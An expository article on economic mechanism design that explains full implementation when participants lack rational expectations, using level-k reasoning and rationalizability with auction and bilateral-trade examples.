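# Full implementation without rational expectations: requiring every solution of a mechanism to yield the prescribed outcome

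## The implementation problem and the assumption of rational expectations

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would bring it about. Maskin (2007), in his prize lecture *Mechanism Design*, called it the "engineering" side of economic theory. The planner, who chooses the rules, may be a government deciding which roads to build or an auctioneer selling a painting. The best outcome depends on facts that the participants know and the planner does not. If the auctioneer knew who valued the painting most, she could give it to that person. Since she doesn't, she needs rules under which the participants' choices reveal this information, even though each participant acts in her own interest.

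Implementation theory is the study of when such rules exist. Most of its classical results rest on the strong assumption that each participant correctly foresees how the others will behave, which economists call rational expectations. More recent work keeps the planner's problem but drops this assumption.

### One object and two buyers

Suppose the planner has a single object and two possible buyers, Ines and Tom. Each values it at either 40 or 100, knows his or her own value, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be 40 or 100. A buyer who gets the object gains its value minus the price, and a buyer who doesn't get it gains nothing.

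An agent's type, $t_i$, is what she privately knows. It includes her preferences and her beliefs about the other agents' types, $p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$, where $t_{-i}$ denotes the types of everyone except $i$. In the example, a type is just a value, 40 or 100, and a type profile $t$ is a pair of values.

A social choice function $f$ assigns one outcome, possibly a lottery, to each type profile. Suppose the planner's $f$ gives the object to the buyer with the higher value, who pays the other buyer's value. If the values are equal, a coin toss decides who gets the object, and the winner pays the common value. If the planner does not care how ties are broken, then the function that gives every tie to Ines is also acceptable, as is the one that gives every tie to Tom. A collection of acceptable functions like this is called a social choice set, $F$.

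A mechanism $\gamma = (M, g)$ consists of a set of messages for each agent and an outcome function $g$ that maps the agents' messages to an outcome. A sealed-bid auction is a mechanism in which the messages are bids. In a direct mechanism, the planner asks each agent for her type and applies $f$ to the answers. A strategy $\sigma_i$ specifies a message for each type of agent $i$ ("bid 40 if my value is 40, bid 60 if it is 100"), and a strategy profile $\sigma$ consists of one strategy for each agent. The composition $g\circ\sigma$ is again a social choice function, which gives the outcome that results at each type profile. The planner wants $g\circ\sigma$ to equal $f$.

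### Where rational expectations enter

Agents rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To work this out, Ines has to deal with two separate unknowns: Tom's type, and what Tom does with the type he has. Her beliefs $p_i$ cover the first. For the second she needs an expectation about his strategy. Rubbini (2024), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, writes $e_{i,t_i}$ for the strategies that type $t_i$ of agent $i$ expects the others to use. Her message $\sigma_i(t_i)$ is a best reply to that expectation if, for every other message $m_i$ she could send,

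$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(\sigma_i(t_i), e_{i,t_i}(t_{-i})), t)\mid t_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(m_i, e_{i,t_i}(t_{-i})), t)\mid t_i\big].$$

Nothing so far requires the expectation to be right. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept for people with private information, adds exactly one equation for every type of every agent:

$$e_{i,t_i} = \sigma_{-i}.$$

That equation is the assumption of rational expectations. Each type expects the others to use the strategies they in fact use, so each type's message is a best reply to actual play. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) likewise describes Nash equilibrium as a situation in which actions are optimal given expectations and the expectations are justified by the actions.

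Equilibrium requires correct expectations as well as best replies. Suppose a planner runs an auction in which bids are whole numbers and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. Ines values the object at 100 and expects Tom to bid 40 whatever his value. Her best reply is 41, for a gain of 59. But suppose Tom actually bids 40 when his value is low and 60 when it is high, and the two values are equally likely. Then a bid of 41 wins only half the time and gives her an average gain of 29.5, while a bid of 61 would always win and give her 39. Her bid is a best reply to the strategy she expects but not to the one Tom uses, so their strategies are not an equilibrium.

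Dropping rational expectations does not change $p_i$, so Ines may still be right that Tom's value is 100 half the time. The two unknowns are easy to confuse because both sound like "beliefs about others".

### Bayesian incentive compatibility

A social choice function is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if, for every agent $i$, every type $t_i$ and every other type $t_i'$ she could pretend to be,

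$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\, u_i\big(f(t_i,t_{-i}),t\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\, u_i\big(f(t_i',t_{-i}),t\big).$$

(With infinitely many types, integrals replace the sums.) The inequality means that if the others report their types truthfully and $f$ determines the outcome, an agent expects to get at least as much by reporting her own type as by reporting any other. Only her report changes on the right-hand side, where her true type still determines both her beliefs and her tastes.

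The planner's $f$ passes this test. A buyer with value 100 who reports truthfully wins at a price of 40 half the time. Otherwise the two buyers tie at 100 and the winner pays 100, so she gains nothing, and her expected gain overall is 30. If she reports 40 instead, she has an even chance of winning at a price of 40 when the other buyer's value is low, and she loses the auction when it is high, so her expected gain is 15. A buyer with value 40 has an expected gain of 0 from reporting truthfully and −15 from reporting 100.

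If the winner instead pays her own value, a buyer with value 100 gains nothing by telling the truth but still gains 15 by claiming 40. This more profitable function therefore fails the test.

BIC is a property of $f$ alone, defined without reference to a mechanism. It still includes an assumption about expectations, because each agent compares her possible reports assuming that everyone else tells the truth. Equivalently, BIC requires truth-telling to be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

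### Why one good equilibrium may not be enough

Partial implementation requires that some solution of the mechanism yield the prescribed outcome. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) recall in *Level-k Mechanism Design* that, when the solution concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a mechanism with an equilibrium that generates $f$ exists if and only if $f$ is BIC. If $f$ is BIC, truth-telling is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism and yields $f$. Conversely, if some type gained by posing as another under $f$, she would also gain by sending that other type's message in any mechanism whose strategies generate $f$, so those strategies could not be an equilibrium.

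Full implementation asks for more: the mechanism has at least one solution, and every solution yields the prescribed outcome at every type profile.

The auction shows the difference between the two. In the direct mechanism for the planner's $f$, suppose Ines always reports 100 and Tom always reports 40, whatever their values. Ines then always wins at a price of 40, and neither of her types can do better. If Tom claimed 100, he would tie with Ines and pay 100 if he won the toss, so he would risk a loss if his value is 40 and gain nothing if it is 100. Both are therefore best replying with correct expectations. Yet when Ines's value is 40 and Tom's is 100, the object goes to Ines instead of Tom. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the same construction for any number of bidders with values between 0 and 1, in which one bids 1, all the others bid 0, and nobody gains by deviating.

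In some mechanisms, truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best reply whatever the other participants do. According to *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007), many of these mechanisms have several Nash equilibria, including some with the wrong outcome.

One might answer that the truthful equilibrium is the natural one to play, and that Tom in particular has no reason to accept the other. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found this defence suspect, mainly because the agents may all prefer an untruthful equilibrium. In their example, a manager wants a team to work hard, but the team would rather shirk. If the incentive scheme has an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, it is reasonable to suppose the team will choose it.

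In a laboratory experiment, *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) studied a principal and a worker in a direct mechanism with two dominant-strategy equilibria, one that the designer wants and one that is best for the worker. When the experimenters framed a misreport as an explicit lie, play moved away from the worker's preferred equilibrium and toward truthful reporting. So people are somewhat drawn to telling the truth, but how strongly depends on the wording, and a planner who needs the right outcome every time would not want to rely on it.

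### Nash implementation

The theory of full implementation began with a simpler case, complete information, in which the agents all know the state of the world (everyone's preferences, for instance) and only the planner does not. A social choice rule $F$ then assigns to each state $\theta$ a set of acceptable outcomes. A mechanism implements the rule in Nash equilibrium if, in each state, the equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism are exactly those the rule prescribes:

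$$g(NE(\gamma,\theta)) = F(\theta)\quad\text{for every state }\theta.$$

*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999), which had circulated since 1977, defined full implementation in Nash equilibrium and gave the first general results. The definition requires that every acceptable outcome can arise in a Nash equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium exists, and that every Nash equilibrium leads to an acceptable outcome. Maskin also showed that any rule that can be fully implemented in this sense must have a property now called Maskin monotonicity.

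The lecture of 2007 has a small worked case. An energy authority must pick one fuel for Alice and Bob, who know which of two states holds. These are their rankings, best first:

| | Alice | Bob | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority lets Alice choose Top or Bottom and Bob choose Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice prefers Top when Bob chooses Left, so the only equilibrium gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob prefers Right when Alice chooses Bottom, so the only equilibrium gives gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning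 which state it is in.

Even here, an expectation has to be correct. If Alice in state 1 wrongly expected Bob to go Right, she would choose Bottom, hoping for gas, and they would end up with nuclear power, her last choice.

With complete information, the difficulty usually lies in requiring *every* equilibrium to yield the prescribed outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe a scheme for three or more agents in which the planner asks everyone to name the state and ignores a single dissenter. Because no agent can change the outcome alone, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report the true state or for everyone to report the same false one.

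When agents have private information, Bayesian Nash equilibrium replaces Nash equilibrium, and social choice sets replace social choice rules. A mechanism implements $F$ if every function in $F$ equals $g\circ\sigma$ for some equilibrium $\sigma$, and $g\circ\sigma$ belongs to $F$ for every equilibrium $\sigma$. The central result, from Jackson's *Bayesian Implementation* (1991), is that in economic environments with three or more people, such a mechanism exists if and only if $F$ satisfies incentive compatibility, closure, and a version of monotonicity adapted to private information.

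(The word "weak" is a trap in this literature. De Clippel and colleagues use it for partial implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom use it where every equilibrium outcome is acceptable but some acceptable outcomes may never arise.)

### Players who are new to the game

All of this assumes that expectations are correct, $e_{i,t_i}=\sigma_{-i}$. People might form correct expectations through long experience with the same game, but a planner's mechanism is often new to them, and Rubbini finds the assumption hardest to accept in that case.

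The best-known evidence comes from a guessing game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). In each session, 15 to 18 people sat in a classroom and each wrote down a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to $p$ times the average of all the numbers won 20 marks, about $13. Nagel ran three sessions with $p = 1/2$, four with $p = 2/3$ and three with $p = 4/3$, each with four rounds.

For $p$ below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If the highest number anyone chose were above 0, the target would lie below it, and the person who chose it would do better by choosing a lower number. In the first round of the sessions with $p$ below 1, nobody chose 0, and only 6 percent chose a number under 10. The average choice was 27.05 with $p=1/2$ and 36.73 with $p=2/3$.

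The guesses still followed a pattern. Suppose $p=1/2$ and a player thinks the others will average 50. Her best reply is about 25. If she expects the others to reason the same way, she guesses about 12.5, and so on. For both $p=1/2$ and $p=2/3$, Nagel found that almost half of the first-round guesses were close to the first or second of these steps. Only 6 to 10 percent were at the third step or beyond. Theories of level-k reasoning model behaviour on this pattern.

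The game is a clean test of rational expectations because it has a single equilibrium and no private information, so confusion over which equilibrium to play, or over other people's types, cannot explain the result. Guessing above 0 was not necessarily a failure of reasoning, because with $p=1/2$ the winning target was about 13.5, and a person who guessed 13 predicted the others' behavior better than a person who guessed 0 would have. We cannot tell from the guesses how people reasoned, since somebody who wrote 25 may have expected an average of 50 or may simply have stopped calculating. Guesses also fell toward the equilibrium over the later rounds, which fits the view that the assumption is weakest for beginners.

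Wrong expectations do not explain every laboratory failure. Saijo and colleagues point to second-price auction experiments in which very few subjects bid their true values. Bidding one's true value in these auctions is a best reply to whatever the others do, so wrong expectations about the other bidders cannot be the reason. Those subjects failed to best reply, which is a different and in some ways more serious departure from the theory. De Clippel and colleagues still assume that agents best reply and change only where their expectations come from. Rubbini likewise considers a planner who has an accurate model of the agents' payoffs and of their beliefs about types but is unsure how they will play.

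## Solutions as sets of strategy profiles

Level-k reasoning and Bayesian Nash equilibrium make different assumptions about what agents expect of one another. A planner who wants to compare such theories, or who doesn't know which of them is right, needs a common way to write them down. A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each mechanism $\gamma$ a set $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ of strategy profiles, those that are possible under the theory. Rubbini puts no further condition on the rule, so a solution need not be an equilibrium of any kind. Each solution $\sigma$ induces a social choice function $g\circ\sigma$, so the solution set induces a collection of them.

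For complete information, *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) defines a solution concept as a function that takes a mechanism and everyone's preferences and returns a set of action profiles. Preferences must be a separate input because an action profile doesn't specify what people would have done with other preferences. With private information, a strategy profile specifies a message for every type, so one set $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ describes play at every type profile, with the agents, types, beliefs and utilities held fixed.

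### Expectations and responses

To see where a solution set comes from, Rubbini splits the solution concept in two. An expectation profile $e$ lists, for every type of every agent, the strategies $e_{i,t_i}$ that she expects the others to use. A theory of expectations $E$ says which expectation profiles are allowed in each mechanism, and a theory of response $R$ says which strategy profiles may follow from a given $e$. A strategy profile is a solution if it is a possible response to some allowed expectations:

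$$\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)=\bigcup_{e\in E(\gamma)}R(e).$$

In most of the theories here, $R(e)=B(e)$, where $B(e)$ is the set of strategy profiles in which every type's message is a best reply to what that type expects. These theories differ only in $E$.

This definition does not require $e$ to match $\sigma$. In the auction where the winner pays her own bid, Ines's bid of 41 was a best reply to a mistaken expectation about Tom. Tom's bids, 40 or 60 depending on his value, are best replies if he expects Ines to bid 59. If $E(\gamma)$ allows both expectations, the two strategies form a solution, even though both bidders are wrong about each other.

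One expectation per type is enough even for an agent who is unsure what the others will do. If Ines thinks Tom is equally likely to use either of two strategies, she can treat them as one strategy that randomizes equally between the two. If she maximizes expected utility, this doesn't change her expected utility from any message she could send. With several opponents, she may also expect their messages to be correlated.

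Rubbini interprets $E(\gamma)$ as the set of expectation profiles to which the planner assigns positive probability. A large $E(\gamma)$ therefore means that the planner is cautious, not necessarily that the agents are confused.

### Equilibrium and level-k reasoning as special cases

For Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the allowed expectation profiles are those that could be correct, in that some $\sigma\in B(e)$ satisfies $e_{i,t_i}=\sigma_{-i}$ for every agent and type. The theory of response then picks out the best replies that make them correct:

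$$R_{BN}(e)=\{\sigma\in B(e):\ \sigma_{-i}=e_{i,t_i}\ \text{for every } i \text{ and } t_i\}.$$

The equation is imposed twice because an agent who is indifferent between several messages can best reply to correct-looking expectations with a message that nobody expected, which would make the others' expectations wrong. The restriction on $R$ excludes such cases.

Level-k reasoning begins with an anchor $\alpha$, a strategy profile that represents people's gut reaction to the mechanism. In the version of de Clippel and colleagues, the set $S_i^1$ contains agent $i$'s best replies to the anchor $\alpha_{-i}$, and $S_i^{k+1}$ contains her best replies to any profile in $S_{-i}^k$. The planner sets an upper bound $K\ge 2$ on the levels. A strategy profile $\sigma$ is a solution if each $\sigma_i$ belongs to $S_i^{k_i}$ for some level $k_i$ between 1 and $K$, and the levels can differ from agent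 to agent.

In terms of $E$ and $R$, each agent expects the others either to follow the anchor or to play strategies of some level below $K$. All her types share this expectation, and $R=B$. The solutions exclude level 0 because the anchor exists only in people's beliefs about others. De Clippel and colleagues allow every combination of levels because a person's depth of reasoning can vary from one mechanism to the next, and a planner has no good way to identify it.

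A trading example of Crawford's, which de Clippel and colleagues rework, shows how much the combinations matter. A buyer has value $v$ for an object and a seller has cost $c$, both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer names a bid and the seller an ask. If the bid is at least the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Each trader's anchor is to name a number uniformly at random.

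A level-1 buyer who bids $b$ therefore expects a gain of

$$\int_0^b\Big(v-\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)\,da = vb-\tfrac34 b^2,$$

which is largest at $b=\tfrac23 v$. The same calculation for a level-1 seller gives an ask of $\tfrac23 c+\tfrac13$. A level-2 buyer knows that a level-1 seller never asks less than $\tfrac13$, and bids $\tfrac23 v+\tfrac19$ if her value is at least $\tfrac13$. A level-2 seller with a cost of at most $\tfrac23$ asks $\tfrac23 c+\tfrac29$.

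Now take $v=0.7$ and $c=0.3$:

| Buyer's level | Seller's level | Bid | Ask | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.533 | no trade |
| 2 | 1 | 0.578 | 0.533 | trade at 0.556 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.467 | 0.422 | trade at 0.444 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | trade at 0.500 |

All four rows come from solutions of the same mechanism. The two people, their values and their beliefs about each other's values are the same throughout.

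### Interim correlated rationalizability

Level-k solutions depend on the anchor, about which a planner may know nothing, but rationalizability does not require one. A message is rationalizable if an agent could send it when she best replies, is certain that the others do, is certain that they are certain of it, and so on. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, defined the version for private information and proved that it yields exactly the messages consistent with these assumptions.

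The construction works by deletion. Let $C$ assign to each type $t_i$ a set of messages $C_i(t_i)\subseteq M_i$ that are still in play. Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2020), in *Interim Rationalizable Implementation of Functions*, define an operator $b$ that keeps a message $m_i$ for type $t_i$ if there is a belief $\lambda_i$ over the others' types and messages such that

1. $\lambda_i(t_{-i},m_{-i})>0$ only if $m_{-i}\in C_{-i}(t_{-i})$,
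2. the probabilities that $\lambda_i$ gives to the others' types are $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$,
3. $m_i$ maximizes $\sum_{t_{-i},m_{-i}}\lambda_i(t_{-i},m_{-i})\,u_i(g(m_i',m_{-i}),t)$ over all messages $m_i'$.

The agent's beliefs about types are fixed, but she can believe anything about messages as long as she assigns probability zero to deleted ones. The operator $b$ is monotone, meaning that if $C$ is contained in $C'$, then $b(C)$ is contained in $b(C')$, because a larger set of messages permits more beliefs. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a largest $C^*$ with $b(C^*)=C^*$. The messages in $C_i^*(t_i)$ are the rationalizable messages of type $t_i$. When the message sets are finite, we can find $C^*$ by starting from all messages and applying $b$ until it deletes no more. In an infinite mechanism, there may still be messages to delete after infinitely many rounds, and the process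 has to continue from there.

When the theory of expectations is rationalizability, $E(\gamma)$ contains every $e$ in which each type expects only rationalizable messages from each type of the others. If best replies are in pure strategies, the solutions are all the strategy profiles that choose one rationalizable message for each type. Different types of the same agent can hold different expectations, as Kunimoto and colleagues stress, whereas in equilibrium they all expect the same strategies.

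It matters that $C^*$ is the *largest* fixed point. Rubbini has a small game in which both players have one type and choose among A, B and C (the row player's utility comes first):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **C** | −2, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A is the only best reply to A, so the sets containing only A for each player form a fixed point of $b$. When both players choose between B and C, the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch, so each player has B as a best reply to one of these messages and C as a best reply to the other. The largest fixed point therefore keeps all three messages for both players, giving nine rationalizable profiles. Only one of them, A with A, is an equilibrium in pure strategies.

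Changing $E$ alone changes these numbers substantially. If the anchor is A for both players, the only level-k solution is A with A. If the anchor is B and $K=2$, the row player chooses B at level 1 and C at level 2, while the column player chooses C at both levels. This gives two solutions, and neither is the equilibrium. Rubbini also considers a variant of rationalizability that limits beliefs in advance. If each player can only believe that the other chooses B or C, A is dominated and four profiles remain, none of which is the equilibrium.

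Full rationalizability never excludes an equilibrium in this way. In finite games with private information, every Bayesian Nash equilibrium uses only rationalizable messages, a known result restated in *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026). Equilibrium messages are best replies to one another, so no round of deletion can be the first to remove one.

Cohen and Li note that level-k play survives $k$ rounds of deletion whatever the anchor, but may not survive more. In their example, player 1 knows whether the state is good (probability 3/4) or bad, and her dominant strategy is to take part exactly when it is good. Player 2 decides whether to enter without knowing the state. Entering gives him 1 if player 1 takes part. If she stays away, it gives him −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Staying out gives him 0.

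Suppose that player 1 takes part with probability 3/4 in every state under the anchor. A level-1 player 2 then expects entry to yield $\tfrac34(-1)+\tfrac14(-5)=-2$ when she is absent and $\tfrac34(1)+\tfrac14(-2)=\tfrac14$ overall, so he enters. A level-2 player 2 realizes that she stays away only in the bad state. Entry is then worth $\tfrac34(1)+\tfrac14(-5)=-\tfrac12$ to him, so he stays out. Entry is therefore part of a level-k solution but is not rationalizable.

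The word "correlated" refers to how much freedom players' beliefs have. Dekel and colleagues allow a player to think that the others' actions are correlated with a state of nature that none of them observes. In their betting game, one of two equally likely states decides who wins. A player who bets against a bettor gains 2 in one state and loses 4 in the other, and a player who bets alone loses 1. Betting is rationalizable for both players, because each can expect the opponent to bet only in the state where the opponent loses. That forecast makes a bet worth $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-1)=\tfrac12$, although the two players' forecasts cannot both be right. Kunimoto and colleagues have no separate state of nature, so in their version beliefs can connect messages to payoffs only through the others' types.

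### A two-by-three mechanism

Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, has a mechanism small enough to list every solution. The agents, Row and Column, each have type 1 or −1, and the four type profiles are equally likely. Row sends U or D, Column sends L, M or R, and the outcome is a, b or c:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | a | b | b |
| **D** | b | c | c |

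Row's utility is $t_R$ from a, 0 from b and 1 from c. Column gets the same utility from all three outcomes.

When $t_R=-1$, D is better for Row by 1 whatever Column does, so U is deleted in the first round. When $t_R=1$, if Row thinks that Column sends L with probability $q$, U gives her $q$ and D gives her $1-q$. U is a best reply if $q\ge\tfrac12$ and D is if $q\le\tfrac12$, so both survive. Column is always indifferent, so all three of his messages survive for both of his types.

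Row therefore has two rationalizable pure strategies, "U if 1, D if −1" and "always D". Column has $3\times3=9$, so there are $2\times9=18$ rationalizable pure-strategy profiles.

M and R lead to the same outcome, so Column's strategy affects the outcome only through which of his types send L. There are four possibilities, and combining them with Row's two strategies gives eight different social choice functions. When $t_R=-1$, the outcome is b if Column sends L and c otherwise, so we can tell which of his types send L. We can then tell from the outcome when $t_R=1$ whether Row sent U or D.

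An equilibrium requires Row to be right about $q$. Since Column's two types are equally likely, $q$ is 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many of them send L:

| Column's types that send L | Column's strategies | Row's best reply if $t_R=1$ | Equilibria | Functions from equilibria | Rationalizable profiles | Functions from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | D | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| exactly one | 4 | U or D | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
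| both | 1 | U | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | | **13** | **6** | **18** | **8** |

The five rationalizable profiles that are not equilibria induce two functions that no equilibrium induces. One gives b when $t_R=1$ and c when $t_R=-1$. The other gives b at every type profile.

With level-k reasoning, the number of profiles depends on the bound $K$. Suppose everyone is at level 1 and Column's anchor is a random choice among his three messages. Row then expects L with probability 1/3 and always sends D, which leaves nine profiles and four functions. But a level-1 Column can send any message, so a level-2 Row with type 1 can justify either of hers. When $K\ge2$, the level-k solutions are therefore the same 18 profiles for every anchor.

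Rubbini uses the example to show that a message can matter even if nobody sends it. Suppose Row sends U if her type is 1 and D if it is −1, while Column sends M if his type is 1 and R if it is −1. No type sends L in this solution. Yet if the planner removes L, U always gives Row 0 and D always gives her 1, so U is no longer rationalizable and the solution disappears. The direct mechanism for the same function has the same defect, because Row's report alone would decide between b and c, so both of her types would report −1 and the outcome would always be c. Removing unsent messages never destroys a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, however, because it only takes away deviations.

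### Recombination

The two functions missing from the equilibria come from combining strategies from different equilibria. In one equilibrium, Row plays "U if 1, D if −1" and Column always sends L. In another, Row always sends D and Column always sends M. If Row plays her strategy from the first and Column plays his from the second, the outcome is b when $t_R=1$ and c when $t_R=-1$. If Row always sends D and Column always sends L, the outcome is always b. Both combinations are rationalizable, but neither is an equilibrium, because Row gets 0 when her type is 1 and could have had 1 by switching.

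A solution set allows recombination if, whenever $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are solutions, $(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$ is also a solution. Suppose that $\sigma$ is a best reply to the expectations $e$, and $\sigma'$ to the expectations $e'$. If agent $i$ keeps her expectations from $e$ and everyone else keeps theirs from $e'$, each agent's strategy in $(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$ is still a best reply to her own expectations. The combined profile is therefore a solution if $E(\gamma)$ allows the combined expectations.

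Under rationalizability, combining strategies from different solutions gives another solution, because the only restriction on an agent's expectations is that the others send rationalizable messages, and this does not depend on what the others expect. Under level-k reasoning, each agent's expectation comes from her own level, and every combination of levels is allowed. In the trading example, the level-2 buyer and the level-1 seller come from two different solutions, and they trade at a price that neither solution gives. If the planner knew that both traders had the same level, $E(\gamma)$ would no longer allow this combination. Recombination in level-k models therefore comes from the planner's uncertainty about agents' levels, and best replies alone would not produce it.

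Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires all agents' expectations to match one strategy profile. If agent $i$ takes her expectations from one equilibrium and the others take theirs from another, usually no single profile makes them all correct. Two-person zero-sum games are one exception, because any combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium.

Rationalizability allows even finer recombination. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) describes the deletion as running type by type, as if each type were a separate agent. One type of Ines can therefore take her message from one solution while another type takes hers from a second. Level-k solutions do not generally permit this, because a level applies to all of a person's types. A buyer who bids like level 1 when her value is above ½ and like level 2 when it is below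 ½ is not following a strategy of either level.

In the direct mechanism for Ines and Tom, recombination can leave a participant with a loss. Suppose Ines always reports 100, as in the equilibrium with the wrong outcome, while Tom tells the truth. Her strategy is a best reply because she expects Tom always to report 40, and his is a best reply to any strategy of hers, so this profile is also a rationalizable solution. When her value is 40 and his is 100, both report 100 and tie, so half the time Ines pays 100 for an object worth 40 to her.

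## The uniqueness requirement: every solution must give the same outcome

The 18 rationalizable solutions of the two-by-three mechanism produce eight different social choice functions. A planner who wants one particular function $f$ can't use that mechanism, because she doesn't control which solution people play. For full implementation she needs

$$g\circ\sigma=f\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma).$$

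Rubbini calls this the uniqueness requirement. It covers every solution and every type profile, so a mechanism fails if a single solution gives the wrong outcome at a single type profile, however rarely the planner expects to see that solution. In terms of expectations, the outcome has to be $f(t)$ for every expectation profile in $E(\gamma)$ and every response to it. (A separate requirement, that at least one solution exist, keeps a mechanism with no solutions from passing by default.)

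Only the outcome has to be unique. Suppose an auctioneer lets people write their bids in red or black ink and ignores the colour. The choice of ink adds many solutions but no new outcomes, so an auction that met the requirement with black ink alone still meets it.

Under rationalizability, every combination of rationalizable messages is a solution, so uniqueness can be checked directly on messages. At each type profile $t$, every profile $m$ of rationalizable messages must satisfy $g(m)=f(t)$. Kunimoto and colleagues define uniqueness this way, except that they allow the outcome to differ from $f$ at type profiles that no agent considers possible.

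Lotteries count as outcomes. In the auction for Ines and Tom, $f$ settles a tie by a coin toss, so every solution must also settle it that way. Suppose a mechanism has two solutions, one giving every tie to Ines and the other giving every tie to Tom. Even if the planner thinks the two are equally likely, the mechanism does not implement $f$, because each solution has to give the right lottery by itself, and $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ contains no probabilities for averaging over solutions. A planner who is happy with any of these tie-breaking rules should aim for a social choice set instead.

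### The double auction with two levels of reasoning

The trading example shows how easily a familiar mechanism fails. In *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading*, Crawford (2021) worked out what level-1 and level-2 traders do in this mechanism. The price is halfway between bid and ask, and $v$, $c$ and the anchor are all uniform between 0 and 1. An outcome is whether the two trade and, if so, at what price.

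Level-1 traders bid $\tfrac23v$ and ask $\tfrac23c+\tfrac13$. They trade if the bid is at least the ask, which means $v\ge c+\tfrac12$.

A level-2 buyer best replies to a level-1 seller, whose ask is uniform between $\tfrac13$ and 1, with density $\tfrac32$. If she bids $b\ge\tfrac13$, she expects to gain

$$\frac32\int_{1/3}^{b}\Big(v-\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)\,da.$$

If the buyer raises her bid $b$ slightly, she also trades with sellers who ask $b$ and gains $v-b$ from each of these trades. But the price she pays in every trade she would have made anyway rises by half the increase in her bid. The two effects balance when $v-b=\tfrac12(b-\tfrac13)$, which gives $b=\tfrac23v+\tfrac19$ for $v\ge\tfrac13$.

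A level-2 seller faces level-1 bids that are uniform between 0 and $\tfrac23$. If she raises her ask, she loses trades worth $a-c$ each and gains half of the increase on each remaining trade. These effects balance when $a-c=\tfrac12(\tfrac23-a)$, so her ask is $\tfrac23c+\tfrac29$ for $c\le\tfrac23$.

For $v\ge\tfrac13$ and $c\le\tfrac23$, the four combinations of levels give these outcomes:

| Buyer's level | Seller's level | Trade if | Price | $v=0.7$, $c=0.4$ | $v=0.9$, $c=0.1$ |
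|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $v\ge c+\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac16$ | no trade | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | $v\ge c+\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac29$ | no trade | 0.556 |
| 1 | 2 | $v\ge c+\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac19$ | no trade | 0.444 |
| 2 | 2 | $v\ge c+\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac16$ | trade at 0.533 | 0.500 |

If the traders may be at either level, uniqueness fails. When $v=0.7$ and $c=0.4$, two level-2 traders trade and two level-1 traders don't. (Rubbini's draft offers $v=c=\tfrac14$ as a case where two level-2 traders would trade. That can't be right, because the seller would ask $\tfrac7{18}$ and the buyer would bid at most $\tfrac13$.)

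The last column shows a less obvious failure. When $v=0.9$ and $c=0.1$, everyone trades, and the price is the same for two level-1 traders as for two level-2 traders. The solution set also contains the mixed pairs, which trade at different prices, so a planner who checked only pairs with matching levels would miss the failure. Where a solution concept allows recombination, the planner has to check the combined profiles as well as the original ones.

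Even if the planner knew that both traders were at level 2, the auction could have more than one outcome, because a trader who expects no profitable trade is indifferent between many bids. A level-2 buyer with a value of 0.3 thinks that no seller asks less than $\tfrac13$, so any bid up to $\tfrac13$ is a best reply. Suppose the level-2 seller has a cost of 0.05 and asks about 0.256. If the buyer bids 0.3 they trade, and if she bids 0 they don't. Crawford assumes that traders who expect no trade name their own values, which gives the auction a single outcome for two level-2 traders.

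### When everyone is at level 1

Level-1 traders have no such ties, since each has one best reply to the anchor. If the planner knows that both traders are at level 1, the double auction has one solution and therefore implements a function. Under this function, the traders trade if $v\ge c+\tfrac12$, at a price of $\tfrac13(v+c)+\tfrac16$.

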